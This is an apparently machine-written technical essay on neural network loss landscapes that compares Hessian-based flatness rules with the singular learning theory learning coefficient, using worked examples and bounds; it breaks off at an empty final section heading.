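# Degeneracy and Curvature: When They Predict Different Preferred Solutions in Neural Networks

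## Loss, curvature and the volume of near-optimal parameters

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training searches for parameter values that make the function fit a set of examples. In a large network, many settings fit the examples equally well, and two networks that agree on every training example can disagree on other inputs. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, recalls a finding by Zhang and colleagues that large networks reach zero training error even when the labels are pure noise. So a good fit cannot by itself explain why the settings that training finds in practice predict well on new data.

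Two accounts predict which of several equally good solutions learning prefers. The older one is based on curvature, meaning how steeply the error rises as the parameters move away from a solution, and it predicts a preference for solutions where the error rises gently. The other comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that uses tools from algebraic geometry. It is based on the volume of parameters around a solution that are nearly as good, and how fast that volume shrinks as less extra error is allowed. It predicts a preference for degenerate solutions, where the volume shrinks slowly. The two accounts often agree, and finding the cases where they don't requires exact definitions.

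### Loss and curvature

The network has d parameters, written together as w. The training loss L_n(w) is the network's average error over the n training examples. The population loss L(w) is its average error over the true distribution that the examples came from. Training can use only L_n, but the theory is mostly about L, because L_n changes with every fresh sample of data. Furman and Lau (2024) make this point in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* when they define their measure of complexity. A minimum w* is a parameter setting from which no small change lowers the loss.

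The standard description of a minimum uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at that point. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. For example, L(x, y) = x² + 100y² has its minimum at the origin, where the Hessian is diagonal with eigenvalues 2 along x and 200 along y. A step of 0.1 from the origin along x raises the loss by 0.01, and the same step along y raises it by 1.

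Researchers who study curvature usually summarize the eigenvalues with one number, the sharpness, such as their sum (the trace, 202 here) or the largest of them (200). Flatness is low sharpness. The number of non-zero eigenvalues is the Hessian rank r, which is 2 here. When every eigenvalue is positive, the minimum is the bottom of a bowl whose shape the Hessian determines to leading order. A zero eigenvalue means only that the loss has no second-order term in that direction, so the loss might stay constant along it or rise as a fourth power.

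### Counting the nearly optimal parameters

The loss near a minimum w* can also be described by volume, without derivatives. Take a ball around w* small enough that no point in it has lower loss than w*. For a small tolerance ε, let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters in this ball whose loss is less than L(w*) + ε. For the loss x² + 100y², these parameters fill an ellipse with half-axes √ε and √ε/10, so V(ε) = πε/10. For x² + y², they fill a disc of area πε. The higher curvature in y makes the area ten times smaller at every tolerance, but the area is proportional to ε in both cases.

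The contrast between curvature and exponent is easier to see with one parameter. The loss w² stays below ε on an interval of length 2ε^(1/2). The loss w⁴ has the same minimum, but it stays below ε on an interval of length 2ε^(1/4). The loss w²/100, a very shallow bowl, stays below ε on an interval of length 20ε^(1/2).

| Loss | Length of the interval below ε | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.0001 | ε = 0.00000001 |
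|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 2ε^(1/2) | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| w²/100 | 20ε^(1/2) | 2 | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| w⁴ | 2ε^(1/4) | 0.63 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

At the coarsest tolerance, the shallow bowl has a larger volume of near-optimal parameters than w⁴. The volumes are equal at a tolerance of 0.0001, and at the finest tolerance w⁴ has ten times the volume of the bowl. With a still shallower bowl, the volumes would still become equal, but at a smaller tolerance. Curvature sets the constant that multiplies the power of ε, but as ε goes to zero, the exponent determines which volume is larger, whatever the constants are.

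Losses with many parameters can combine such behaviours in complicated ways, yet the volume always follows one law. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, a review by the founder of singular learning theory, gives it for any analytic loss (one that equals a convergent power series around each point):

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1) as ε → 0.

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and the integer m, which lies between 1 and d, is its multiplicity. For w² the law holds with λ = 1/2 and m = 1, for w⁴ with λ = 1/4 and m = 1, and for x² + 100y² with λ = 1, m = 1 and c = π/10. A lower λ means a more degenerate minimum. Watanabe's original coefficient describes the whole parameter space. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines the version for the neighbourhood of a single minimum, which is the relevant one for comparing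 solutions. The paper also interprets λ in terms of bits. Halving an already small tolerance shrinks the volume by a factor of 2^λ, so specifying a parameter to within the new tolerance takes λ more bits.

The loss a²b², with a and b both between −1 and 1, shows the effect of the multiplicity m. It is zero on the two axes. The parameters with loss below ε form a cross whose arms narrow away from the centre, with area 4√ε × (1 + ½ log(1/ε)). The exponent of ε is 1/2, so λ = 1/2, and there is one factor of log(1/ε), so m = 2. The loss a² on the same square also has λ = 1/2, but its minima form a single line, its area is just 4√ε, and m = 1. At ε = 0.0001 the areas are about 0.22 and 0.04. Between two minima with equal λ, the one with the larger m has more near-optimal volume around it, by a logarithmic factor.

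A few rules give λ for most small examples. A direction in which the loss grows as t^(2k), independently of the others, contributes 1/(2k) to λ. When the loss is a sum of terms in separate parameters, the contributions add, so x² + 100y² has λ = 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. When the loss is a product of such terms, λ is the smallest contribution by Watanabe's rule, and m is the number of factors that attain it. For other losses, one first has to find coordinates in which the loss becomes a simple product of powers. A theorem of Hironaka guarantees that such coordinates exist and implies that λ is rational.

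*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes regions with small λ as "more degenerate, or flatter", and other work in the field does the same. This use of "flatter" causes trouble because low λ and low sharpness are different properties, even where they occur together. In the table, w²/100 has fairly low curvature at its minimum, but its λ is 1/2, the same as for w².

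### Why networks do not sit in isolated bowls

If every minimum of a network had positive curvature in all d directions, λ would be d/2 at each of them, and we could not use it to tell them apart. This is roughly the case in small classical models. *Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) describes overparameterised networks as having continuous families of parameter settings that fit equally well.

This can happen in two ways. The first involves ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. If a unit's input is negative on all the data, the unit is dead, and the weights leading out of it can take any value without changing the loss. The second involves products of weights. Suppose a network computes a·b·x from an input x with average square 1, and the right answer is x itself. Its squared-error loss is (ab − 1)², which is zero along the whole curve ab = 1, since doubling a and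 halving b leaves the product unchanged. At the point a = b = 1 the Hessian has eigenvalues 4 and 0. Now let the right answer always be 0. The loss becomes a²b², which is zero on the crossed axes from before, and both eigenvalues are zero at the crossing. Changing only the data raised m at the most degenerate minimum from 1 to 2. In larger networks λ itself depends on the data, which Furman and Lau stress as a difference from the classical case.

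*Information-Theoretic Local Minima Characterization and Regularization* (2019) repeats a list of sources of degeneracy by Orhan and Pitkow, which adds duplicate units and linearly dependent units to the dead unit. The paper then assumes isolated minima in order to build a curvature-based measure, and notes that a singular Hessian violates this assumption. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) show in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* that in feedforward ReLU networks trained on a regression task, the Hessian of the population loss is singular at every parameter that reproduces the true function, so the assumption fails at all of them.

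The mildest form of degeneracy is a smooth valley. Murfet and colleagues call a case minimally singular when, near each minimum, suitable local coordinates turn the excess loss into c₁w₁² + … + c_r w_r², with every c positive and the other d − r coordinates absent. The minima then form a smooth set, and the loss curves upward in every direction off it. For such a valley

V(ε) ∝ ε^(r/2) / √(c₁c₂…c_r),

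so λ is half the Hessian rank and the curvatures enter only through the constant. The curve ab = 1 is of this kind, with r = 1 and λ = 1/2. The loss w⁴ is not, and neither is a²b² at the crossing, where the Hessian rank is zero and λ is still positive.

Few exact values of λ are known for realistic networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) credits Aoyagi and Watanabe with the known values for reduced-rank regression. It credits Aoyagi alone with those for deep linear networks (networks that only multiply matrices) and with several results for three-layer networks, some of them only upper bounds. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (Graziani, 2026) adds polynomial networks at a certain class of points, where λ is half the difference between the number of parameters and the dimension of the architecture's symmetry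 group. The same formula holds for ab = 1, where two parameters and one continuous symmetry give λ = 1/2. For networks used in practice, researchers estimate λ by sampling.

### From volume to preference

A region's volume affects how strongly it is preferred once there is a probability distribution over parameters. Bayesian statistics starts from a prior φ(w), a density that describes which parameters are plausible before any data arrive. If the loss on one example is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to it (as squared error is, up to constants, under Gaussian noise), then exp(−nL_n(w)) is the probability of all n examples under w. By Bayes' rule, the posterior, which is the distribution over parameters after seeing the data, is proportional to φ(w) exp(−nL_n(w)). Integrating this expression over a region gives the region's unnormalised posterior mass, and the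 negative logarithm of that mass is the region's free energy F. The lower a region's free energy, the more posterior mass it has.

The link to V(ε) takes one step. Near a minimum, write the loss as its minimum value plus an excess. The factor exp(−n × excess) stays close to 1 where the excess is well below 1/n, and is practically zero where the excess is many times 1/n. The mass near w* is therefore roughly exp(−nL_n(w*)) × V(1/n), times the prior density at w*. Put ε = 1/n into the volume law, take minus the logarithm, and out comes

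F = nL_n(w*) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O(1),

where O(1) stands for a remainder that stays bounded in probability as n grows. The shortcut ignores the random gap between L_n and L. Controlling that gap near a singularity is one of the two mathematical problems that Watanabe's theory had to solve, and under his assumptions the gap affects only the bounded remainder.

Suppose a loss has two equally good minima, one shaped like w² and the other like w⁴, and the prior is uniform. The integrals can be done exactly, and they show that the posterior puts about 10 times as much mass around the w⁴ minimum with n = 10,000 examples, and about 100 times as much with 100 million. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) gives a two-parameter example in which the excess loss behaves like q² × [(c − s)² + (q − c)²] for a fixed non-zero number s. This loss is zero on the line q = 0 and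 at the isolated point q = c = s. Near a point on the line, the near-optimal parameters fill a strip of area proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2. Near the isolated point, they fill a region comparable to a disc, with area proportional to ε, so λ = 1. Both fit perfectly, but the posterior concentrates on the line, with odds that grow as √n. The prior changes those odds only by a constant factor.

*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) gives a general formula for the log posterior odds between two minima, which is n times the difference in their losses plus log n times the difference in their λ, up to smaller terms. If the losses are equal, the minimum with lower λ is more probable. Otherwise, the two terms can favor different minima, and the loss term grows far faster with n.

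At an isolated bowl, λ = d/2 and m = 1, and the expansion reduces to the classical penalty of ½ log n per parameter. Levine derives this penalty using the Laplace approximation, which treats the posterior as a Gaussian around the minimum. Curvature enters through the bounded remainder, which includes half the logarithm of the Hessian's determinant. Isolated bowls with equal loss also have equal λ, so curvature and the prior density determine which one the posterior favors. If one eigenvalue of the Hessian is zero, though, the determinant is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. Murfet and colleagues conclude that the Laplace approximation is invalid for neural networks.

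Watanabe proves the expansion for examples drawn independently from one distribution, a closed and bounded parameter set, an analytic loss, and a prior that is positive at the minima. The proof also requires a condition called relatively finite variance. This means that, for the log-probabilities that the best parameter and w assign to an example, the average squared difference is at most a constant times the average difference. The condition holds automatically if some parameter reproduces the true distribution exactly, and also at a regular, bowl-shaped minimum. Otherwise it can fail, and Watanabe notes that the free energy then behaves differently. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the condition is for real data. Their local version of the result also requires w* to be at least as degenerate as the other minimisers close to it. ReLU networks need separate treatment because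 ReLU is not analytic at zero. The result is also asymptotic, so it does not give the size of the bounded remainder at the n of an actual dataset.

A larger gap between the theorem and practice is that networks learn by gradient descent, not by computing a posterior. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the parameters a small step downhill on the training loss, usually with a slope estimated from a small random batch of examples, and ends at a single point. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) presents singular learning theory as a theory of Bayesian learning, and its use for networks trained by gradient descent as a later, proposed extension. Wang and Murfet call the idea that gradient descent finds the solutions the posterior favours "a hypothesis rather than a theorem", though they count their own experiments as evidence for it. Levine lists whether this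 idea is true as a central open question, but points to work by Khan and Rue that derives stochastic gradient descent as an approximation to a Bayesian update.

Suppose two minima have equal or nearly equal loss, but one has lower sharpness and the other has lower λ. Which one does learning prefer, by what rule, and does the preference come from the posterior or from the training algorithm?

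## What each account says is preferred

In work on neural networks, "flat" has at least three meanings, and each gives a different rule for ranking minima. These meanings all trace back to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), who defined a flat minimum in *Flat Minima* as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays approximately constant. They argued from minimum description length that such minima correspond to simple networks with little overfitting, because weights that only have to be roughly right take few bits to write down.

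This definition, a large region within a fixed tolerance, does not use the Hessian and is closer to V(ε) at a single value of ε. Later authors often replace the region with a function of the Hessian H. The determinant rule prefers the minimum with the lowest log det H, the sharpness rule prefers the lowest trace or lowest maximum eigenvalue, and the rank rule prefers the fewest non-zero eigenvalues. The degeneracy rule prefers the lowest λ and, if λ is equal, the highest m. All four rules compare minima with equal loss.

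### The determinant rule

The determinant rule comes from the Laplace approximation. Suppose w* is an isolated minimum and all the eigenvalues h₁, …, h_d of its Hessian are positive. Close to w*, the loss is approximately L_n(w*) + ½(w − w*)ᵀH(w − w*). The posterior factor exp(−nL_n(w)) is then approximately a Gaussian bump, whose width along the i-th eigenvector is 1/√(n h_i). The product of the d widths gives the volume of the bump, and minus the logarithm of its mass is

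F ≈ nL_n(w*) + (d/2) log n + ½ log det H + constant,

where the constant collects the prior density at w* and powers of 2π. The first two terms are the same for all isolated minima with equal loss, which leaves ½ log det H. The bowls x² + y² and x² + 100y² have determinants 4 and 400, so their free energies differ by ½ log 100 ≈ 2.3, which matches the tenfold difference in their low-loss areas.

Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, used this expression to explain why some minima generalise better than others. They assume a Gaussian prior with density proportional to exp(−τ|w|²/2) and count it as part of the cost. The eigenvalues of the total cost are then n h_i + τ, and the penalty is

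½ Σ log((n h_i + τ)/τ).

Each term measures how much the data have narrowed the plausible range in one direction. If h_i = 0, the data have not narrowed it, and the term is ½ log 1 = 0. Away from exact minima, some eigenvalues of the cost can fall below τ, and Smith and Le propose leaving those out of the sum. In both cases, a flat direction adds nothing to the penalty. For large n, the penalty becomes (r/2) log n plus half the sum of log(h_i/τ) over the r non-zero eigenvalues. The determinant rule therefore includes a count of the curved directions, r, and the term containing that count is the part that grows with n.

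Smith and Le tested the idea on a logistic regression with 785 parameters, trained on 800 images of handwritten zeros and ones. They computed the Bayesian evidence, exp(−F) for the whole model, at many strengths of regularisation. With correct labels, the evidence was highest at the strength that gave the lowest test loss. With random labels, the evidence was always lower for the trained model than for guessing. But logistic regression is convex, so it has no competing minima, and the experiment compared only priors. They did not compute the evidence for deep networks because the Hessians were too large.

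In *Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning*, Zhang, Saxe and colleagues (2018) let the number of parameters grow in proportion to the number of examples. The sum of the d log-eigenvalues then grows as fast as nL_n, so a wide minimum can have lower free energy than a narrow one with lower training loss. They call −(1/2d) Σ log h_i the entropy of a minimum, and acknowledge that the formula assumes non-zero eigenvalues, which can fail in deep networks. They trained a small network 50 times on 500 images to tell aeroplanes from cars, and computed its 1,320 eigenvalues each time. About a tenth were slightly negative, so they discarded every eigenvalue smaller than the magnitude of the most negative one. All 50 solutions fitted the training images perfectly, and those with higher entropy tended to have lower test error.

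The entropy formula omits log n and the prior scale, which cancel when every minimum has d non-zero eigenvalues, so a discarded direction counts as if its eigenvalue were 1. A direction with eigenvalue 0.01 adds ½ log 100 ≈ 2.3 to the sum if it is kept, while a perfectly flat direction adds nothing. The formula therefore treats the gently curved direction as wider than the flat one. Smith and Le's version avoids this because it measures every eigenvalue against τ.

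In *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Murfet and Wei (2023) call Zhang and colleagues' analysis "correct in spirit" but object to its use of the Laplace approximation at singular minima. They add that even with the near-zero eigenvalues removed, the measure misses some forms of degeneracy.

### Sharpness and rank

The sharpness rule still works when some eigenvalues are zero, because a zero adds nothing to the trace and is the largest eigenvalue only if all of them are zero. Smith and Le credit several earlier authors with suggesting that minima with low curvature generalise better, and they cite a finding by Krueger and colleagues that the largest eigenvalue rises when deep networks train on random labels. But neither the trace nor the largest eigenvalue appears in the free energy, so the rule needs another justification, such as the behaviour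 of training algorithms.

The sharpness rule can also conflict with the determinant rule. Suppose one minimum has a single curved direction with eigenvalue 200, and another has 1,000 curved directions with eigenvalue 0.1. The second has a lower trace (100 against 200) and a much lower largest eigenvalue. But with τ = 1 and 10,000 examples, Smith and Le's penalty is about 7 for the first minimum and about 3,450 for the second, so the posterior overwhelmingly favours the first.

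The rank rule gives the same preference as the posterior here, because the rank is the number of curved directions, regardless of how curved they are. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (Muta and Imaizumi, 2026) treats the rank as a measure of effective dimension and relates it to an older measure by MacKay, Σ h_i/(h_i + δ), where the h_i are eigenvalues and δ is a threshold. Eigenvalues far above δ each add almost 1 to the sum, while those far below it add almost nothing. As δ goes to zero, the sum becomes the rank. When δ is much larger than every eigenvalue, the sum is approximately the trace divided by δ. Rank and trace are therefore the two extremes of one family, and the choice of threshold matters a great deal for a real network. In small networks with GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU, Muta and Imaizumi found that the eigenvalues decay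 gradually, which makes the exact rank hard to determine.

The Hessian rank has one clear advantage over sharpness: no smooth invertible change of coordinates can alter it at a minimum. The same is true of λ. On the curve ab = 1, the loss (ab − 1)² has one non-zero Hessian eigenvalue, 2(a² + b²), so the rank is 1 everywhere on the curve. But the eigenvalue is 4 at a = b = 1 and about 200 at a = 10, b = 0.1, although the network computes the same function at both points. Dinh and colleagues raised this objection to curvature in general. Smith and Le reply that it does not apply to the Bayesian evidence, since anyone who rescales the weights has to rescale the prior too.

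### Where zero eigenvalues come from

Whether rank and λ agree depends on how the loss behaves along the directions with zero curvature, and hence on why the curvature is zero there. For squared error at a perfect fit, the Hessian is a sum, over every output on every example, of that output's gradient multiplied by its own transpose. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) use this in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* to find structures inside a network that produce zero eigenvalues. These eigenvalues appear when a layer's activations, or the gradients passed back to it, are linearly dependent over the data, and when ReLU units are active on exactly the same examples.

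The same sum limits the rank, since each output on each example adds at most 1. A similar limit holds for cross-entropy when the fit is nearly perfect. Zhang and colleagues used a network with two outputs and 500 images, so at least 320 of the 1,320 eigenvalues had to be close to zero. Discarding eigenvalues therefore did more than correct for numerical noise.

Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, uses symmetry to explain the small eigenvalues that a shortage of data cannot. Most of the small eigenvalues remain near zero when examples outnumber parameters, and also in the Hessian of the population loss.

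A continuous symmetry of the weights, such as the one behind the curve ab = 1, produces zero eigenvalues in the Hessian because it keeps the loss constant along a whole path. Lau and colleagues observe that the posterior should therefore favour solutions with more continuous symmetry, other things being equal. A discrete symmetry, such as swapping two hidden units, maps one minimum to another and creates no flat direction, but it can still affect the Hessian. If a group of transformations leaves the Hessian at some point unchanged, and one direction there has zero curvature, then every direction the group can map it to also has zero curvature, so one zero eigenvalue can imply many.

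Arjevani finds that small changes to the architecture, the data distribution or the way of measuring distance between parameters reveal highly symmetric reference points close to the original setting. The Hessians at these points have more symmetry than the weights. One example is a three-layer ReLU network that sorts points from k Gaussian clusters into k classes. At the reference point, only 2k − 1 eigenvalues stay away from zero, which is 29 for 15 clusters. Undoing the change breaks the symmetry slightly and separates equal eigenvalues. One group of k − 1 splits into k − 1 distinct large eigenvalues. This explains an earlier observation by Sagun and colleagues that the number of large eigenvalues follows the number of classes.

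In a regression example, Arjevani finds groups of eigenvalues that are close to zero but positive. Each of these adds one to the rank but almost nothing to the trace.

### Where rank and degeneracy must agree

At a minimally singular minimum, on the floor of a smooth valley, λ = r/2. Lau and colleagues derive this from the free energy with the Morse–Bott lemma, which supplies local coordinates in which x₁, …, x_{d−r} run along the valley floor and the loss is exactly

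L(w*) + y₁² + … + y_r².

The next step is to integrate exp(−nL) over a small neighbourhood. Each y contributes a factor of √(π/n), up to a negligible error, and the integral over the x coordinates contributes a factor that tends to a constant as n grows. The mass is therefore proportional to exp(−nL(w*)) × n^(−r/2), and

F = nL(w*) + (r/2) log n + O(1).

The curvatures affect only the O(1) term, through the change of variables. Lau and colleagues conclude that the posterior depends first on rank, favoring the lowest, and then on curvature among minima of equal rank. The derivation uses the population loss, but it also holds for the average free energy for training data under Watanabe's conditions.

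The rank rule and the degeneracy rule agree on a linear network from Muta and Imaizumi. It multiplies a five-dimensional input by three matrices, which reduce it to three dimensions, then two, then one. The correct output is always zero, so the network is perfect whenever one matrix is zero. They assume the other two matrices have full rank. Of the 23 eigenvalues, 2 are non-zero if the last matrix is zero, 3 if the middle matrix is zero and 5 if the first matrix is zero. The values of λ are 1, 3/2 and 5/2 respectively. (Their text gives 1/2 instead of 1, but their own formula gives 1.) Both rules put the solutions in that order.

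The O(1) term can still be large. For example, two smooth valleys might have ranks 10,000 and 10,100, with n = 50,000, so that log n ≈ 10.8. The difference in rank favours the first valley by 50 × 10.8 ≈ 540 units of free energy. If the non-zero eigenvalues all equal τ in the second valley and are 12 per cent higher in the first, curvature favours the second valley by 5,000 × log 1.12 ≈ 570 units, which outweighs the difference in rank. The rank rule and the degeneracy rule both describe the limit of large n, and 50,000 is too small to reach that limit in this case.

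### How far rank and degeneracy can part

At other minima, the loss can have fourth-order or higher terms along the directions with zero curvature. Bushnaq and colleagues note that λ then no longer equals half the rank, and that the same is true where sets of minima cross. Muta and Imaizumi prove that λ is at least half the rank (r ≤ 2λ) at every local minimum of an analytic population loss. They credit Wang, Hoogland and colleagues with an earlier sketch of the idea.

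The proof splits the loss into two parts. First rotate the coordinates so that u₁, …, u_r cover the curved directions and v covers the other d − r. For each small v there is one best choice of u nearby, because the loss curves upward in u. Measuring u from that best choice and rescaling it gives

L = L(w*) + u₁² + … + u_r² + R(v),

where R(v) is the extra loss that remains even with the best u. All second derivatives of R are zero at v = 0. The third-order terms must vanish too, because a cubic changes sign when v does, and R cannot be negative next to a minimum. So R is of fourth order or higher, and close to the minimum R(v) ≤ C|v|⁴ for some constant C.

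Deleting R can only lower the loss. That can only enlarge the low-loss volume V(ε), so it cannot raise λ. The r squares that remain have learning coefficient r/2, which proves Muta and Imaizumi's inequality. They stop there, but the same decomposition also gives an upper bound. Replacing R(v) by C|v|⁴ raises the loss and shrinks the volume, so it cannot lower λ. The squares again contribute r/2, and |v|⁴ contributes 1/4 for each of its d − r coordinates. Together,

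r/2 ≤ λ ≤ r/2 + (d − r)/4 = (d + r)/4.

For a network with a million parameters and a Hessian of rank 10,000, λ can lie between 5,000 and 252,500. With 50,000 examples, the free energies at the two ends of that range differ by about 2.7 million.

Since u and v are separate, their contributions to λ add, so λ is exactly r/2 plus the learning coefficient of R. The rank rule leaves out the second term, which is zero only if R is zero throughout a neighbourhood, that is, at a minimally singular minimum. For another minimum of the same network with higher rank, the bounds guarantee a λ at least as high only if that rank is 505,000 or more. If a continuous symmetry carries w* along an s-dimensional family of equivalent parameters, the loss depends locally on only d − s coordinates, and the upper bound falls to (d − s + r)/4.

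Muta and Imaizumi also work out a case that lies strictly between the bounds. A linear network with 26 parameters connects three inputs to ten outputs through two hidden units, and the target needs only one of the units. The network fits perfectly if the spare unit's incoming weights, outgoing weights, or both are zero.

| Spare unit's zero weights | Hessian rank r | r/2 | λ | (d + r)/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
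| Incoming only | 14 | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| Outgoing only | 21 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 11.75 |
| Both | 12 | 6 | 7 | 9.5 |

When both sets of weights are zero, two families of perfect solutions cross. The remainder R behaves like |p|²|q|², where p has nine coordinates and q has two. R has no second-order terms at the crossing, so the rank drops to 12. Its learning coefficient is 1, and adding this to half the rank keeps λ at 7. This solution ranks above the one with only the incoming weights at zero under the rank rule, but the two tie under the degeneracy rule because both have λ = 7 and m = 1.

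Muta and Imaizumi estimated λ by sampling in small GELU networks, where its exact value is unknown, and found that 2λ̂ was roughly an upper bound on the number of large eigenvalues. The results for ReLU networks, whose loss is not analytic, did not clearly support this bound.

They also use the inequality to bound the generalisation error near a perfect solution, with a leading term proportional to √(λ/n). This bound does not favour λ over the rank, because their proof first reaches an exponent of r and then replaces it with 2λ, which is at least as large. Keeping the rank r would give an equal or tighter bound.

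### The four rules compared

Two rules disagree about a pair of minima with equal loss if they rank the pair in opposite orders, or if only one rule distinguishes between the two minima. The critical case is a fourth-order direction, along which the loss grows as the fourth power of distance. Such a direction adds 1/4 to λ when it is independent of the others, while a curved direction adds 1/2 and an exactly flat one adds nothing. All three Hessian rules treat a fourth-order direction as exactly flat.

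| Rule | Equal rank | Unequal rank | Higher-order flatness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determinant | Prefers the lower product of non-zero eigenvalues | Undefined if any eigenvalue is zero; in Smith and Le's form, prefers the lower rank once n is large enough | Same as exactly flat |
| Sharpness | Prefers the lower trace or largest eigenvalue | Same, whatever the ranks | Same as exactly flat |
| Rank | Tie | Prefers the lower rank | Same as exactly flat |
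| Degeneracy | Tie if both minima are minimally singular; otherwise prefers the lower learning coefficient of R, then the higher m | Prefers the lower rank if both are minimally singular; otherwise either can have the lower λ | Costs more than exactly flat, less than curved |

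## Minima with the same Hessian and different learning coefficients

Two minima with equal loss and the same Hessian tie under all three Hessian rules, but they don't always tie under the degeneracy rule, because λ also depends on higher derivatives of the loss. Two-parameter losses are enough to show how far apart the values of λ can be.

### One curved direction

The losses x², x² + y⁶ and x² + y⁴ are all zero at the origin, where their Hessians have eigenvalues 2 and 0. The trace, the largest eigenvalue, the rank and Smith and Le's penalty are therefore the same for all three.

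Each loss is a sum of terms in separate parameters, so their contributions to λ add. Aoyagi (2025) proves this rule for any number of separate groups of parameters in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*. The x² term contributes 1/2 in all three losses, while y contributes 0 in the first, 1/6 in the second and 1/4 in the third. The areas in the table are for x and y between −1 and 1.

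| Loss | λ | Area below ε = 0.0001 | Area below ε = 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 1/2 | 0.04 | 0.0004 |
| x² + y⁶ | 2/3 | 0.0078 | 0.000017 |
| x² + y⁴ | 3/4 | 0.0035 | 0.0000035 |

A scaling argument gives the same exponents and also works for losses that don't split into separate terms. For x² + y⁴, multiplying x by t² and y by t multiplies the loss by t⁴ and areas by t³, so V(ε) must be proportional to ε^(3/4). The argument fails if the low-loss region reaches the edge of the square, as it does for the loss x².

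λ depends on how the loss grows with y when x is chosen to minimize the loss at each y. The fourth derivative along the uncurved direction can therefore give the wrong λ, because it holds x fixed. For example, the loss (x − y²)² has the same Hessian at the origin as the three losses above, and along the y axis it equals y⁴, just as x² + y⁴ does. But it is zero on the whole parabola x = y². With x − y² as a new coordinate, the loss becomes a plain square, so λ is 1/2 rather than the 3/4 of x² + y⁴.

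*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) turns this kind of reasoning into an algorithm for any polynomial in two variables. The algorithm uses an older construction, the Newton polygon. Each term xᵃyᵇ gives a point (a, b), and the construction takes the smallest convex region that contains every such point and everything above and to the right of it. The diagonal a = b enters this region at some point (δ, δ). Then λ = 1/δ, unless some factor of the terms on the boundary repeats more than δ times.

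For x² + y⁴, the boundary runs from (2, 0) to (0, 4) and meets the diagonal at δ = 4/3, which gives λ = 3/4. The loss (x − y²)² has the same boundary, but its factor x − y² appears twice, which is more than 4/3, so the algorithm changes coordinates and starts again. Earlier versions of the method could repeat this step forever on some polynomials. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues prove a limit on the number of steps and give λ for the cases where the coordinate changes would never end.

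### No curved directions

At a minimum with a zero Hessian, every curvature measure takes its lowest possible value. With two parameters, the bounds from the previous section then allow any λ up to 1/2. Four examples have their minimum at the origin:

| Loss | Where the loss is zero | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| x²y⁴ | Both axes | 1/4 | 1 |
| (x² − y³)² | A curve with a sharp point at the origin | 5/12 | 1 |
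| x²y² | Both axes | 1/2 | 2 |
| x⁴ + y⁴ | The origin only | 1/2 | 1 |

By Watanabe's rule, λ for a product is the smallest of its factors' contributions. In x²y⁴ the factors contribute 1/2 and 1/4, so λ = 1/4. This loss is zero on exactly the same set as x²y², which has λ = 1/2, so the Hessian and the set of minima together do not determine λ.

For the curve with a sharp point, called a cusp, multiplying x by t³ and y by t² multiplies the loss by t¹² and areas by t⁵, so λ = 5/12 at the cusp. The Newton polygon gives the same value, with δ = 12/5, and the factor x² − y³ repeats only twice, which is within the limit. Everywhere else on the curve λ is 1/2, so the cusp is the curve's most degenerate point.

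A comment under the online post *Why I stopped being into basin broadness* notes that w⁴, w⁶, w⁸ and so on have the same second derivative at the minimum but different λ. It also leaves finding λ for w₁⁴w₂⁶ as an exercise, and the product rule gives 1/6.

Such high powers also occur in neural networks. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues study a network that applies the same 2×2 weight matrix at every layer and squares each unit's value between layers. The matrix has two free parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, and its entries are θ₁ + θ₂, θ₁² (twice) and θ₂². The target is zero, so θ₁ = θ₂ = 0 is a perfect solution. With one layer, the Hessian at this solution has rank 1 and λ is 3/4. With two, three, four and five layers, the Hessian is always zero, but λ is 1/4, 3/28, 1/20 and 3/124, respectively.

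This sequence follows from the scaling argument. If θ₁ + θ₂ shrinks by a factor of t² while θ₂ shrinks by t, every entry of the matrix shrinks by about t². Each extra layer squares what comes before it and multiplies by the matrix again, so the power of t in the loss roughly doubles with each layer, while the power of t in the area stays at 3.

### How much posterior mass this is worth

A gap of 1/4 in λ has a modest effect if it comes from a single direction. Suppose the loss is x² around one minimum and x² + y⁴ around another, with a uniform prior over equal squares. With n examples, the first minimum has about 1.1 × n^(1/4) times as much posterior mass as the second. This ratio is about 6 with 1,000 examples and about 35 with a million, so a thousand times as much data increases it only 5.6-fold.

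But the exponents add over directions. If the loss is exactly flat along 100 directions at one minimum and rises as a fourth power along them at the other, the two Hessians are still identical, while the odds in favor of the flatter minimum grow as n^25. Going from 1,000 examples to a million multiplies those odds by 10^75. The leading term of the free energy difference is 25 log n, which is about 173 at n = 1,000 and 345 at n = 1,000,000.

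The multiplicity m has a weaker effect. Both x²y² and x⁴ + y⁴ have a zero Hessian and λ = 1/2, and only m differs. The cross-shaped low-loss region of x²y² has 4.8 times the area of the region for x⁴ + y⁴ at a tolerance of 0.001, and 8.5 times the area at 0.000001.

### A whole line of minima against a single point

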